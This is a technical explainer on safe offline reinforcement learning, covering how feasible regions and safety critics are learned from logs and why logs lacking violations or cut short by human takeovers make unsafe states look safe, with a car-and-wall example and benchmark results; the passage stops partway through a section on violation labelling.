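# Learning where safety ends from data that never reached the boundary

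## What is a feasible region, and how is it learned from a log?

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller observes the state of a system, picks an action, receives a reward, and adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to pick actions, to increase the total reward. On a real vehicle or in a chemical plant, errors can break things or hurt people. Offline reinforcement learning avoids such errors during training by learning from a log, a fixed dataset of states, actions and next states produced by an earlier controller or human operator. Safe offline reinforcement learning adds a safety rule that the trained policy must respect. Several methods first estimate the set of states from which a policy can still respect that rule. A careful operator rarely leaves this set, so the log contains few or no examples from outside it.

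### A car and a wall

Suppose a car drives straight at a wall. Its state is its distance d from the wall in metres and its speed v in metres per second. The brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s². The safety rule is that d must never fall below zero.

Under full braking the car stops after v²/(2·5) = v²/10 metres, so from 10 m/s it needs 10 metres. If the wall is 12 metres away, the driver can stop with 2 metres to spare. If the wall is 8 metres away, the car will hit it even under full braking, after about 1.1 seconds and at 4.5 m/s. The state at 12 metres is feasible, meaning that some policy can avoid violations from there forever. The state at 8 metres is safe, because the car has not hit anything yet, but infeasible. The feasible region is the set of all states with d ≥ v²/10, and the curve d = v²/10 is its boundary.

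Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study the same task with brakes twice as strong, which puts their boundary at v²/20. Their controller plans a few steps ahead, brakes as little as it can, and only has to keep the car clear of the wall during those steps. With a short planning horizon, the car crashed even from some feasible states, because it kept its speed until it could no longer stop. Checking the rule only now or a moment ahead is therefore a poor substitute for knowing the boundary. With ten steps of a tenth of a second each, the states from which the car stayed safe nearly filled the true feasible region.

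Most real systems have no formula for their feasible region. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use recordings of extreme driving to estimate the region for cars swerving around obstacles on slippery roads, where a manoeuvre that clears the obstacle can still end in a spin. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) do something similar for a humanoid robot under a given walking policy. Their learned function detects the first moment from which the robot will not recover, before it falls or collides, and a headlight on the robot then turns red.

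### Hard constraints and expected cost

A learner needs the safety rule as a number. The constraint function h assigns one to each state: positive if the state violates the rule, zero or negative otherwise. For the car, h = −d works. At 8 metres h is −8, and half a metre past the wall it is +0.5. Jiang and colleagues build theirs from the overlap between two rectangles, the car and the obstacle, combined with a measure of how close the car is to losing stability. (Many logs record no such distance, only a yes-or-no cost label, and h then has to come from the label.)

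A hard constraint requires h ≤ 0 at every step of every run. The more common formulation is weaker. It assigns each violation a cost c and requires only that the expected total cost of a run, usually with later costs counting for less, stay below a limit l. If hitting the wall costs 1, a policy that hits it in one run out of every hundred has an expected cost of about 0.01, well under a limit of 0.05. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) point out in *Safe Score Matching* that even the best policy under such a budget can violate the rule on individual runs. Choosing l also takes tuning or prior familiarity with the task, according to the survey by Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*. Limiting an average makes sense for fuel or wear, but not for hitting walls.

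In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) reject setting l to zero. Because cost is never negative, the predicted total would have to equal exactly zero, and a fitted neural network almost never outputs exactly zero. Any tolerance the designer adds (they use 0.001 in an illustration) implicitly determines where the boundary lies. They prefer a quantity that is clearly negative on one side of the boundary and clearly positive on the other.

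### The feasible value function

That quantity is the feasible value function:

V*(s) = min over policies of max over future steps t of h(s_t), starting from s.

V* is the largest value h reaches when starting from s and following the safest possible policy. The state s is feasible if V* is zero or negative, and the size of V* gives the margin. For the car, the safest policy is full braking, and h is largest where the car stops, so V* = v²/10 − d. At 10 m/s and 12 metres from the wall, V* is −2, so the car stops 2 metres short of the wall. At the same speed and 8 metres away, V* is +2, because in this simplified model the car rolls through the wall and stops 2 metres behind it.

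Control theorists have computed such functions for decades under the name Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. The classical method needs a model of the system and a grid over all its states, and the work grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Ganai and colleagues put the practical limit at about six. Reinforcement learning offers a way around the grid, because the value of a state depends only on its own h and on the value of the state that follows:

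V*(s) = max{h(s), min over actions of V*(s′)},

where s′ is the next state. A learner can start from a guess for V and apply this equation over and over to recorded transitions. Unfortunately the equation has wrong solutions as well as the right one. If h never exceeds 100, then a V that equals 100 everywhere satisfies it perfectly, and a learner that starts there will stay there.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, repaired this with a discount factor γ slightly below 1. In the form that offline methods use, the update is:

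Q(s,a) = (1−γ)·h(s) + γ·max{h(s), V(s′)}, with V(s′) = the lowest Q(s′,a′) over all actions a′.

Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting as safely as possible afterwards. On the right-hand side, γ can be read as the probability that the run continues. With probability 1−γ the run ends and only the present h counts. With probability γ it continues, and the value is the larger of the present h and the worst h still to come under the best later actions. Every positive value originates in a state where h is positive, such as a crash. Because of the maximum, one round of updating passes that value back to any state from which every action leads there, and further rounds pass it back as far as the boundary.

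The discount makes the update a contraction, so applying it to any two guesses reduces the distance between them to at most γ times what it was. Repeating the update therefore converges to the same solution from every starting guess. As γ approaches 1, that solution approaches V*.

At any γ below 1, though, the solution is biased. Discounting can only lower the value, so an exact solution can only make the feasible region too large. For the car under full braking, h rises steadily until the car stops, and the discounted value is a weighted average of h along the path, with the early, harmless steps weighted most heavily. In the infeasible state at 8 metres and 10 m/s, the true value is +2. With steps of a tenth of a second, the discounted value is about +1.3 at γ = 0.99 but about −2.8 at γ = 0.9, which wrongly classifies the state as feasible. Practitioners therefore push γ towards 1 during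 training; one of the baselines that Chen and colleagues test goes from 0.9 to 0.99. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that this still leaves thin margins when the violation lies many steps ahead, which is where thin margins are riskiest for a learned function.

### Replacing the minimum over actions

The update above can be used directly with a simulator, but with a log, the minimum over actions can introduce errors. A neural network that has learned Q from the log outputs a value for every possible action, including actions that nobody took in that state. The values for those actions are extrapolations, and some are much too low, which makes the actions look safer than they are. The minimum selects the lowest value, and the update passes the error back to earlier states. A learner that could drive the car would discover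 the error by trying the action, but a learner with a fixed log has no way to do this.

Zheng and colleagues, whose method goes by the name FISOR, want the minimum over recorded actions only. They could train a second model to estimate which actions the operator might have taken. They borrow a trick from Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, instead. The trick is expectile regression, which amounts to fitting a lopsided average. An ordinary average is the number that minimises the sum of squared gaps to the data. An expectile minimises the same sum with a heavier weight on the gaps to one side. Kostrikov and colleagues use it to find the best reward among recorded actions, so they weight the upper side. FISOR turns it round and fits a separate function V with the loss

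L(u) = |τ − 1(u > 0)|·u², where u = Q(s,a) − V(s),

and 1(u > 0) equals 1 if u is positive and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.9, recorded actions whose Q lies below V get a weight of 0.9, and those above get 0.1. The fitted V sinks towards the lowest Q among the recorded actions, and the closer τ is to 1, the further it sinks. This V(s′) then takes the place of the minimum in the update, and Q never has to rate an action outside the log.

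V and Q need separate fits because, as Kostrikov and colleagues note, a lopsided fit applied directly to outcomes would make lucky actions look good. For example, a driver who coasts towards the wall and is saved by a patch of rough road did not choose a safe action. Q is therefore fitted as an ordinary average over chance outcomes, and the lopsided fit is used only for V, which compares actions.

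The learned boundary depends on whether the operators ever took the safe action and how often they did. Suppose the log holds two actions for the feasible state at 12 metres and 10 m/s, each lasting one second. Full braking has Q = −2. Coasting leaves the car 2 metres from the wall at full speed, so its Q is +8. If the drivers did each equally often, an ordinary average gives +3, the expectile at τ = 0.9 gives −1, and at τ = 0.99 it gives −1.9, close to the true minimum of −2. If only one driver in ten braked, the expectile at τ = 0.9 is +3, which wrongly marks the state as infeasible. Raising τ to 0.99 brings it back to about −1.2. If nobody braked, the expectile is +8 at any τ, and the state comes out infeasible.

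FISOR uses τ = 0.9 throughout. Once it has V and Q, it trains the policy to collect reward in states with V ≤ 0 and to reduce the predicted violation in all other states. Zheng and colleagues tested it on 26 simulated robot and driving tasks from DSRL, a standard benchmark for safe offline learning. It was the only method in their comparison to stay under the cost limit on every task. Its mathematical constraint allows no violations, but the trained policy only approximates that constraint. On one task, in which a simulated car pushes an object, the average cost was 0.89 of the limit.

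### Safety critics and barrier functions

Q is an example of a safety critic, a learned function that predicts future violations or future cost from a state, or from a state and an action. Other safety critics predict the expected total cost, or the probability that a violation will ever happen. A controller typically uses a critic to check the actions it proposes. If the prediction for an action is too high, the controller picks another or hands over to a backup designed only to stay safe. A critic's prediction depends on whose future behaviour it is based on. For example, a driver who never brakes harder than 2 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop from 10 m/s. A critic that predicts this driver's future marks 12 metres as dangerous, although a better driver could stop in 10. The feasible value function is based on the best driver, while a critic that predicts what happened next in the log is based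 on the drivers who produced it.

A barrier function also marks a safe set by its sign, but it limits how quickly the state may approach the edge as well. For the car, Yang and colleagues use B = k·v² − d, with B ≤ 0 inside the set, and require that B at the next step be no more than 0.9 times B now. If B is −10, it may rise to at most −9 in one step. The car therefore starts to slow well before the edge, while a rule that only requires the next state to lie inside the set lets it run up to the edge and then brake hard. With brakes of 5 m/s², k = 0.1 gives the true boundary. A smaller k marks a set that the car cannot stay inside, however it brakes. A larger k excludes states that are safe. For example, Yang and colleagues tried k = 0.5 with their stronger brakes, which requires 50 metres at 10 m/s when 5 would be enough. They add that barrier methods don't in general find the largest valid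 set by themselves and usually need guidance from something like the feasible value function. If the barrier is a neural network, training enforces the condition only at sampled states, so Chen and colleagues caution that a guarantee requires a separate verification step.

### Two ways to get the boundary wrong

A state is falsely safe if the learner classifies it as feasible when it is infeasible or already a violation. A state is needlessly excluded if the learner classifies it as infeasible when it is feasible. One learned region can easily have both kinds of error.

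Suppose a learner puts the car's boundary at v²/20, as if the brakes were twice as strong. It then wrongly treats every state between that curve and the true one as safe. A gate that brakes fully at the learned boundary lets a car at 10 m/s get within 5 metres of the wall before braking, and the car hits at about 7 m/s. FISOR makes this worse because its policy maximizes reward inside the learned region. At 8 metres, full braking would make the crash less severe, but nothing in the policy's objective favours braking there.

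If the boundary is set at v²/5 instead, the gate requires 20 metres at 10 m/s. The car then stops 10 metres short of the wall, and any task near the wall takes longer or doesn't get done. Zheng and colleagues measured this kind of loss by replacing their feasible value function with a prediction of total cost, which made the infeasible region much too large. The normalised reward fell from 0.73 to −0.33 on a task where a simulated car has to run fast, and from 0.20 to zero on one where a four-legged robot runs in circles. The smaller feasible region did not reliably improve safety either. On a drone task, the reward fell and the cost rose from about half the limit to five times the limit. The replacement region was inaccurate as well as small, and a policy that relies on an inaccurate region can move into danger.

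Which error matters more depends on the use. Calling an unsafe state safe can destroy a vehicle or kill someone, while excluding a safe state usually wastes time or money. But a controller that excludes almost everything is useless, so evaluations need to measure both errors. Li and colleagues report how often their method and the methods they compare it with call an unsafe state safe. On their drone and aircraft tasks, a baseline built on expected cost allowed more unsafe behaviour, while earlier baselines built on reachability tended to be too cautious.

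### The formulation in late 2026

New methods still start from this update. In September 2026, Li and colleagues used it to train a controller that can keep collecting data. In October, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) combined a version of it, in which the sign of h is reversed, with the ordinary reward update, so that a single function covers both. In November, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, 2026) presented an offline method that keeps both FISOR's update and its reversed expectile regression. They train two copies of Q, which they call the hazard critic, and use whichever value indicates more danger. They mainly change how the policy uses the critic.

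Wang and Zhang, also in November, keep the goal but drop the discounted value. They begin with every state that breaks no rule and shrink the set in rounds. Each round keeps a state only if some action leads from it to a state that survived the previous round. For the car, the first round removes states from which the next step must cross the wall, the second removes states that must cross it within two steps, and the set approaches d ≥ v²/10. Because the labels are yes or no, they don't weaken with distance from the crash. A later round can still remove a state wrongly labeled safe, but a state wrongly removed never comes back, and its loss can cause the states leading to it to be removed too. Wang and Zhang therefore protect any state that the log shows being followed by enough safe steps. In a log, the removals start at a recorded violation, as do the positive numbers in the discounted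 update.

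## Why does a log without violations make unsafe states look safe?

If no driver in the log ever hit the wall, the log contains no state with a positive h, so the update has no positive value to pass back. The update still converges, but it classifies every recorded state as feasible. A network fitted to those values will usually classify unvisited states as feasible too.

### The value function goes flat

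For FISOR, Zheng and colleagues convert the yes-or-no cost label into h = −1 for a safe state and h = 25 for a violation. In the careful drivers' log every state therefore has h = −1. Putting V = −1 into the update gives

Q(s,a) = (1−γ)·(−1) + γ·max{−1, −1} = −1

for every recorded action. The next step fits V to these Q values with the lopsided average, but a lopsided average of identical numbers is that same number at any τ. V comes out as −1 again, so the guess is a solution.

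The constant −1 is also the only solution on the recorded data. The discount γ, which was added to rule out wrong constant solutions, makes the update a contraction, so every starting guess converges to −1. Suppose the learner starts from V = 5, which marks every state as infeasible. With γ = 0.99, the first round gives 4.94, and each round takes 1% off the remaining distance to −1. After 179 rounds, every value is below zero. If the learner starts from V = −3 instead, the maximum is h, and one round gives −1.

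The last state of a run has no recorded action, so its value is whatever the network outputs there. That output will normally be close to −1, because the target for every neighbouring state is −1.

A graded h, such as the distance to the wall, makes the values differ from state to state but doesn't make any of them positive. The update computes each value from averages and maxima of recorded h, so no value can exceed the highest h in the log, which is zero or negative when the log has no violations.

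None of this shows up as an error during training. If the drivers never left the feasible region, −1 has the correct sign for every state they recorded. Testing on a held-out part of the log doesn't help either, because those states are all safe too, and a function that outputs −1 for any input classifies them all correctly. The designer can detect the problem from the average predicted V. Zheng and colleagues chose the value 25 because their method worked best when that average was near zero. On a log without violations, the 25 never enters the training, and the average is −1 whatever value the designer picks.

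### Classifiers, cost critics and shrinking sets

Other learned safety functions collapse in the same way. A classifier outputs H(s), its estimated probability that a state is safe. For an example labelled "safe", the standard training loss is −log H(s), which falls towards zero as H(s) approaches 1. If all the examples carry that label, training can push H close to 1 for every input by raising the constant in the network's last layer, without using the car's distance or speed.

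A safety critic that predicts total cost also makes unsafe states look safe. Its target is the present cost plus the discounted future cost, and both are zero in this log, so every policy appears to meet every cost limit. Many methods enforce the limit with a penalty proportional to the predicted cost minus the limit. When the limit is zero, that penalty is zero too.

The shrinking sets of Wang and Zhang don't escape the problem either. In round k, a recorded step gets the label

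Y_k = (1 − z)·b_{k−1}(s′),

where z is 1 if the step violated the rule and b_{k−1}(s′) is 1 if the next state survived the previous round. Without violations, every recorded state is in the starting set and z is always 0, so every label in the first round is 1. A well-fitted classifier then removes nothing, all the labels in the second round are 1, and so on for any number of rounds.

Training would still appear to have succeeded. It stops when the share of held-back states that pass has hardly changed for several rounds. Here that share would never change, so training would end after the minimum number of rounds, which is 20 on the benchmark tasks. Wang and Zhang then train a second classifier that approves each proposed action that scores at least 0.99. Its labels would also all be 1, so it would approve almost any action.

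They do prove that their learned set contains no infeasible states. The proof assumes that the classifier's error stays within a fixed bound at every state in the current set, including states that nobody visited, and a log of safe driving can't establish that. Their accuracy test used a very different log. A simulated car moved at constant speed near a round obstacle, often starting close to it, with steering chosen at random or at full lock. Many of these runs must have ended in the obstacle. Trained on 200,000 such steps, the method called only 0.42% of the unsafe states safe. With so many collisions in the same log, FISOR erred towards caution, calling none of the unsafe states safe and wrongly excluding 5.5% of the safe ones.

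### States that nobody visited

Training determines the network's output only at recorded states. A function that equals −1 on the careful drivers' states and is positive beyond the true boundary would fit the log perfectly, but so would a function that equals −1 everywhere. Nothing in the log shows which is right, so which one the network learns depends on how neural networks tend to extrapolate.

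A neural network's output often drifts towards the best constant answer as its inputs become less like the training data. This answer is the one number (or set of probabilities) the network would give if it had to answer without seeing the input. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports this drift on eight image and text datasets, with three different training losses. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the networks' later layers, so the output depended mostly on the constants built into each layer.

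Kang and colleagues used this to make image classifiers more cautious. They trained the classifiers to predict a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess gets −3.5 on average, so the best constant policy is to decline, and a network that falls back on that policy becomes cautious. A network trained on the careful drivers' log instead falls back on −1, which means "feasible", the least cautious answer available.

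Their inputs were images and text, which have far more dimensions than a car's state, and they found exceptions, such as inputs designed to cause errors. So their result doesn't prove that every safety critic will output −1 far from its log. But a network trained on a single label doesn't need to use its input to fit the data. If its output does turn positive somewhere, that place has no particular connection to the wall.

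### Logs that end in a takeover

In the cases so far, every recorded state has been feasible, and the learner has made mistakes only about states outside the log. When humans step in to prevent accidents, the learner also makes mistakes about states in the log.

*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens when people collect data with a robot. Someone sees that the robot is about to hit an obstacle and stops the recording, or moves the robot or the obstacle out of the way. The last state before the intervention breaks no rule, but the robot's momentum would have made it crash within a few steps if no one had stepped in.

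In the car example, suppose the car is 8 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, too close to stop even with full braking. A test engineer stops it with a safety cable and ends the recording. The log now labels a safe but infeasible state "no violation". The label is true at that moment, but the update treats the state as the end of a harmless run. Wang and Zhang's rule explicitly keeps a recording's last state in the safe set if the recording stops without a violation.

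The effect is worse if the recording continues after the rescue, because the next entry shows the car standing still at a safe distance, as though its own action had brought it there. FISOR's lopsided average gives more weight to the safest recorded actions, and this entry makes the car's action look like one of them. Suppose the log holds four runs through nearly the same infeasible state, each with a different recorded action. One ends in a crash, with Q near 25, and the other three end in a rescue, with Q = −1. At τ = 0.9 the fitted V is slightly below zero, so the state counts as feasible. Frequent takeovers can thus outweigh the few violations a log does contain.

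A takeover from a feasible state can also corrupt the log if it stores the wrong action. At 12 metres and 10 m/s, the car still has time to brake. Suppose the controller commands the car to coast and a safety driver hits the brakes. If the log records the controller's command instead of the driver's braking, coasting at 12 metres appears safe.

These are sensible ways to run a test, and Xue and colleagues think the resulting data is valuable. But each takeover removes the steps that connect an infeasible state to its violation, and the update can't locate the boundary without them.

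### How reward then draws the policy outwards

A flat critic would do little harm to a policy that stayed among the recorded states. FISOR's policy also pursues reward. It learns by imitating recorded actions with different weights, and the weights depend on the critic:

- if V(s) ≤ 0, an action with Q(s,a) ≤ 0 gets the weight exp(3·A), where A is its reward advantage, meaning how much more reward it is expected to bring than is typical in that state, and an action with Q(s,a) > 0 gets no weight;
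- if V(s) > 0, the weight depends only on how far the action reduces the predicted violation.

When V and Q are −1 everywhere, the first case always applies and no action's weight is set to zero. Each action's weight is then exp(3·A), so the policy learns by imitation weighted by reward alone. An action whose advantage is higher by 1 gets about 20 times the weight. At run time, FISOR draws 16 candidate actions and executes the one with the lowest Q. If Q is the same for all of them, tiny fitting errors determine which one it executes.

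Reward often increases towards the edge of what is allowed. In the speed tasks of Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, a robot gets more reward the faster it runs, but breaks the rule above a certain speed. Suppose the car likewise gets more reward for arriving quickly. The boldest driver in the log braked from 10 m/s at 11 metres from the wall, one metre before the last point at which the car could still stop. Weighting the data by reward makes the policy imitate that driver most. If the policy approaches slightly too fast, at 11 m/s, and brakes at the same spot, it needs 12.1 metres to stop but has only 11, so it hits the wall at about 3 m/s. The log contains no example of that speed at that distance, so the critic's output there is an extrapolation, most likely −1, which gives the policy no reason to brake earlier.

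Imitating only safe behaviour doesn't prevent this drift. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) fits a policy to a set of safe transitions, but notes that running this policy isn't guaranteed to be safe because it may still give some probability to states outside the set. The method therefore never uses the policy to collect data, only to limit how far the final policy may differ from it.

The second line of FISOR's weights also matters here, because it trains the policy to recover from an infeasible state. In an earlier experiment, Zheng and colleagues set the second weight to zero but still trained on logs with violations, so the boundary was intact. The average cost on six tasks with a simulated car rose from about 0.5 to 4.1 times the limit. On a log without violations, V is never positive, so this part of the training never happens. The policy then gets no warning of infeasible states and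 doesn't learn to recover from them.

### The logs behind published results

The problem seldom shows up in published scores, because the usual test logs contain many violations. Zheng and colleagues tested their method on the DSRL benchmark, as did Wang and Zhang. DSRL, introduced in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023), contains more than 75,000 runs from 38 simulated tasks.

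Liu and colleagues produced these runs by training agents with seven safe reinforcement learning algorithms, not by recording a careful operator. They gradually raised or lowered the permitted cost during training and recorded what the agents did. They also kept the agents' actions fairly random so that the agents would explore more. They then merged the records and thinned out runs with similar reward and cost. Thinning favours variety because it removes some of the many similar runs and keeps the rare ones with very high cost.

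The average cost of a policy that imitates a whole log is a rough measure of how much violation the log contains. In Liu and colleagues' results on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, such a policy averaged about three times the permitted cost across limits of 20, 40 and 80, or roughly 100 units of cost per run. They also supply filters that make the logs harder. One filter deletes high-reward runs from the lower-cost half of the log, so the remaining high-reward runs mostly have high cost. The filtered log still contains many violations.

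Problem statements often assume that the log contains violations. Zheng and colleagues define their log as one with both safe and unsafe runs, and Keswani and colleagues did the same in November 2026. When Wang and Zhang trained their safety classifiers on a quarter of the log, reward and cost on three tasks were about the same as with the whole log. But a quarter of a DSRL log still contains many violations, so we can learn little from this test about a log that has none.

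### Seventeen tasks with the violations removed

Xue and colleagues ran the missing experiment in May 2026, training existing methods on safe data alone in 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In 12 of the tasks, a simple robot or a car has to press buttons, reach goals or push a box while avoiding hazards. The other five are the speed tasks. The researchers deleted all the unsafe data except 100 samples per task, which they kept for their own method, PROCO. PROCO adds a written safety rule and a learned model of the dynamics.

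The table gives the results for the existing methods, averaged over the 17 tasks. Behaviour cloning imitates the log without using reward or cost. CDT generates actions to match a requested reward and cost. LSPC learns to generate safe actions, then searches among them for ones with high reward. CAPS switches between several policies according to the cost limit. CCAC and CPQ raise the predicted cost of unfamiliar behaviour. BCQ-Lag and COptiDICE limit expected cost.

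| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Tasks counted as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.36 | 4.44 | 0 of 17 |
| CDT | 0.57 | 7.84 | 1 of 17 |
| CCAC | 0.08 | 12.55 | 3 of 17 |
| LSPC | 0.38 | 6.99 | 2 of 17 |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 4.96 | 1 of 17 |
| FISOR | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 of 17 |
| CPQ | 0.39 | 17.58 | 1 of 17 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.43 | 8.66 | 1 of 17 |
| COptiDICE | 0.26 | 3.37 | 1 of 17 |

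Each step in an unsafe state adds 1 to a run's cost, and the reported costs are divided by a limit of 10, so FISOR's 10.70 means about 107 unsafe steps per run. A result counts as safe if its average reported cost is at most 1, which allows ten unsafe steps per run, although the stated goal is none. Only 10 of the 153 combinations of method and task met even this standard. Five of those had a cost that rounds to zero, and in three of the five the robot earned zero or negative reward.

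CCAC passed three tasks but performed poorly on them, with rewards of 0.00, −1.51 and −1.01 on a scale where zero is the worst run in the log. Its average cost overstates how unsafe it is, because its cost on one speed task was 97 times the limit. Without that task, the average falls to about 7.3, and FISOR, at 10.4, is clearly more dangerous.

FISOR also did much worse than plain behaviour cloning, which has no safety critic. It earned more reward (0.50 against 0.36) but incurred more than twice the cost. We would expect this if FISOR's critic had gone flat, leaving only reward to guide the policy.

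A comparison with the earlier results of Zheng and colleagues also supports this. Nine of the 17 tasks appear in both papers, with the same cost limit. On these nine, FISOR averaged a cost of 0.35 and a reward of 0.30 when trained on the usual logs. Without the violations, its cost was 12.6 and its reward 0.60. Behaviour cloning's cost instead fell from 6.05 to 4.4, while its reward stayed at about 0.35. Removing the violations helps behaviour cloning because it imitates everything in the log, but severely harms FISOR because it uses those examples to learn where the boundary lies. The two teams didn't use identical settings (Xue and colleagues trained FISOR for twice as many steps, for instance), but such differences are unlikely to explain a thirty-fold increase in cost.

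Behaviour cloning has no critic, so a flat critic can't explain its failure. One cause is that the policy drifts away from the recorded states. Another is that Xue and colleagues removed the unsafe data but deliberately kept states of differing feasibility. The logs therefore still contain states from which a violation was about to follow, along with the actions that led there, and a policy that imitates these actions will head for the same violations. These logs are more like ones cut short by takeovers than ones from an operator who always kept a wide margin. Behaviour cloning might do considerably better with the wide-margin logs.

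The high failure rate also depends on the strict limit of 10. In the DSRL tests, which used limits of 20, 40 and 80, behaviour cloning on runs with few or no violations averaged 0.75 of the limit on Safety-Gymnasium, which counts as safe. A policy with 30 unsafe steps per run would score 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 against those limits and pass with an average of 0.875. Against a limit of 10 it would score 3 and fail, and a requirement of zero violations would be stricter still.

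Xue and colleagues also plotted FISOR's learned values for another task, Ant Circle. A four-legged robot earns reward for running along a circle but must not cross two lines, one on the left and one on the right, that cut off parts of the circle. When trained only on safe data, FISOR's value function failed to separate the feasible states in the log from the infeasible ones. The policy left the region covered by the log and crossed the lines many times. A version of FISOR with access to many unsafe samples could tell the states apart. The plot covers only one task, but it shows the flat critic directly, while the average costs only suggest it.

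### Putting some of the violations back

Xue and colleagues then restored 10, 20, 50 and finally 100% of the unsafe data on the 17 tasks. With 10%, FISOR's average cost fell from 10.70 to about 7. Three random draws of the 10% gave 6.89, 6.75 and 7.05, so the average hardly depends on which violations are in the log. FISOR passed at most two of the 17 tasks in any draw. It became competitive with PROCO only when all the unsafe data was restored, and PROCO was still safer then but earned less reward.

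Restoring the first 10% of violations helped much more on some tasks than on others. On the speed task with HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, FISOR's cost dropped from 16.13 to almost zero, and with the four-legged Ant it dropped from 10.47 to between 0.9 and 1.6. On the easier of the two tasks where a car must reach a goal among hazards, the cost barely changed, from 4.1 to between 3.9 and 4.5. One plausible reason is that a speed limit depends on little more than one number, so a few violations are enough to locate it, while the boundary around a set of hazards depends on their positions and on the car's speed and heading. That can't be the whole explanation, because Swimmer, another robot with a speed limit, didn't reliably improve either. Its cost was 4.5 without any violations in the data and between 4.0 and 7.8 with a tenth of them restored.

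## How much depends on the way violations are labelled?

If the log does contain some violations, what a learner gets from them depends on how they are labelled. For the car and the wall, a signed distance gives h = −d at every step, which tracks how close the wall is. A yes-or-no label at every step records only whether the car has hit the wall yet, and a single label for the whole run records only that the car crashed at some point.

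### Two near misses

One driver brakes from 10 m/s at 15 metres from the wall and stops 5 metres short. Another brakes at 12 metres and stops 2 metres short. With the signed distance, h peaks at −5 on the first run and −2 on the second. The peak rises by one for every metre the driver waits, and a straight line through the two points reaches zero at 10 metres, which is the true boundary, even though neither driver crashed. With yes-or-no marks, h is −1 at every step of both runs, so the labels don't distinguish them.

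Finding the boundary still requires extending the line past the last recorded state, and a neural network won't necessarily do that. So the signed distance contains information about the boundary, but a learner may fail to use it.

People usually supply yes-or-no labels. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm lifts an open bag of sweets. Anyone can see from a photo whether sweets have spilled, but putting a number on how close the bag is to spilling is much harder.

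Graded labels also involve arbitrary choices. In one of Chen and colleagues' humanoid tasks, the obstacle part of the label stays at −1 until the obstacle is within a set distance, rises to 0 as the obstacle gets closer, and jumps to 1 on contact. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) labels a simulated racing car by the smallest of several margins: its distance to the edge of the track, and how far its speed and turning rate are from their limits. Metres and radians per second have no common scale, so the choice of units affects which margin is smallest.

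A classifier can learn a smoother label from yes-or-no marks. Ordinarily, a classifier trained on them tends to give all safe states nearly the same value and then jump at the failure. To reduce this jump, Nakamura and colleagues draw straight lines between safe and failed examples in the network's internal representation of the images, and penalise the classifier when its slope along those lines differs from a fixed value. On a simulated car with two round obstacles, this cut the largest jump in h between consecutive steps from 1.2 to 0.17 without reducing the classifier's accuracy.

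On the real arm, neither version spilled anything in 60 trials. The arm failed to lift the bag in 62% of trials without the smoothing and 20% with it. But each line needs a failed example at one end, so the method can't build a graded label from safe data alone. Its scale also measures how much a state resembles a failure, not the time or distance left before one.

### How far back one mark reaches

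With yes-or-no marks, let h be −1 in a safe state and M in a violation. The violation itself has the value M. If it is unavoidable from the step before, the discounted update gives that step −(1−γ) + γ·M. Repeating this, a state k steps before an unavoidable violation has the value

V = −(1−γ^k) + γ^k·M,

which is positive only while γ^k·(M+1) is greater than 1. At γ = 0.99, that is 68 steps for M = 1 and 324 steps for M = 25. Any infeasible state further back comes out falsely safe, even with unlimited data and a perfect fit.

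This hardly matters for the car. At 8 metres and 10 m/s, the crash is 12 steps of 0.1 seconds away. But a train that brakes at 0.5 m/s² needs a minute and 900 metres to stop from 30 m/s, so an infeasible state can lie almost 600 steps before the collision. The table shows where the exact solution of the update would put the boundary at that speed.

| Label | γ | Reach of one mark | Learned boundary (true: 900 m) |
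|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, M = 1 | 0.99 | 68 steps | 192 m |
| Yes or no, M = 25 | 0.99 | 324 steps | 710 m |
| Signed distance | 0.99 | – | 248 m |
| Yes or no, M = 1 | 0.9995 | 1,385 steps | 900 m |
| Yes or no, M = 25 | 0.9995 | 6,514 steps | 900 m |
| Signed distance | 0.9995 | – | 816 m |

Surprisingly, the signed distance does worse than the cruder yes-or-no label with M = 25. A train that starts braking slightly too late overshoots by only a few metres. With the signed distance, that overshoot has little weight against the hundreds of earlier steps in which h was far below zero, because discounting gives early steps the most weight. The yes-or-no label is the same for a collision at walking pace as for one at full speed, so even a slight overshoot produces a large positive number.

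Zheng and colleagues use M = 25 and γ = 0.99 on all their benchmark tasks. In a variant that imitates recorded driving without using reward, they set M to 1 and keep γ the same, which reduces the reach from 324 steps to 68. In the small navigation task where they plot the feasible region, h is a signed distance to the hazards.

Their rule of thumb, that the average V should be near zero, doesn't require running the policy, but it makes M depend on how common violations are in the log. If one state in 26 had the value 25 and the rest had −1, the average would be zero. A more careful operator of the same robot would record fewer violations, and the rule would give a larger M, although the physics and the true boundary are the same.

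### Why not make M enormous?

A large M does no harm in the exact solution. A feasible state has a path on which h is always −1, so its value is −1 whatever M is. But FISOR uses its lopsided average instead of the exact minimum over actions, and a large M can dominate that average.

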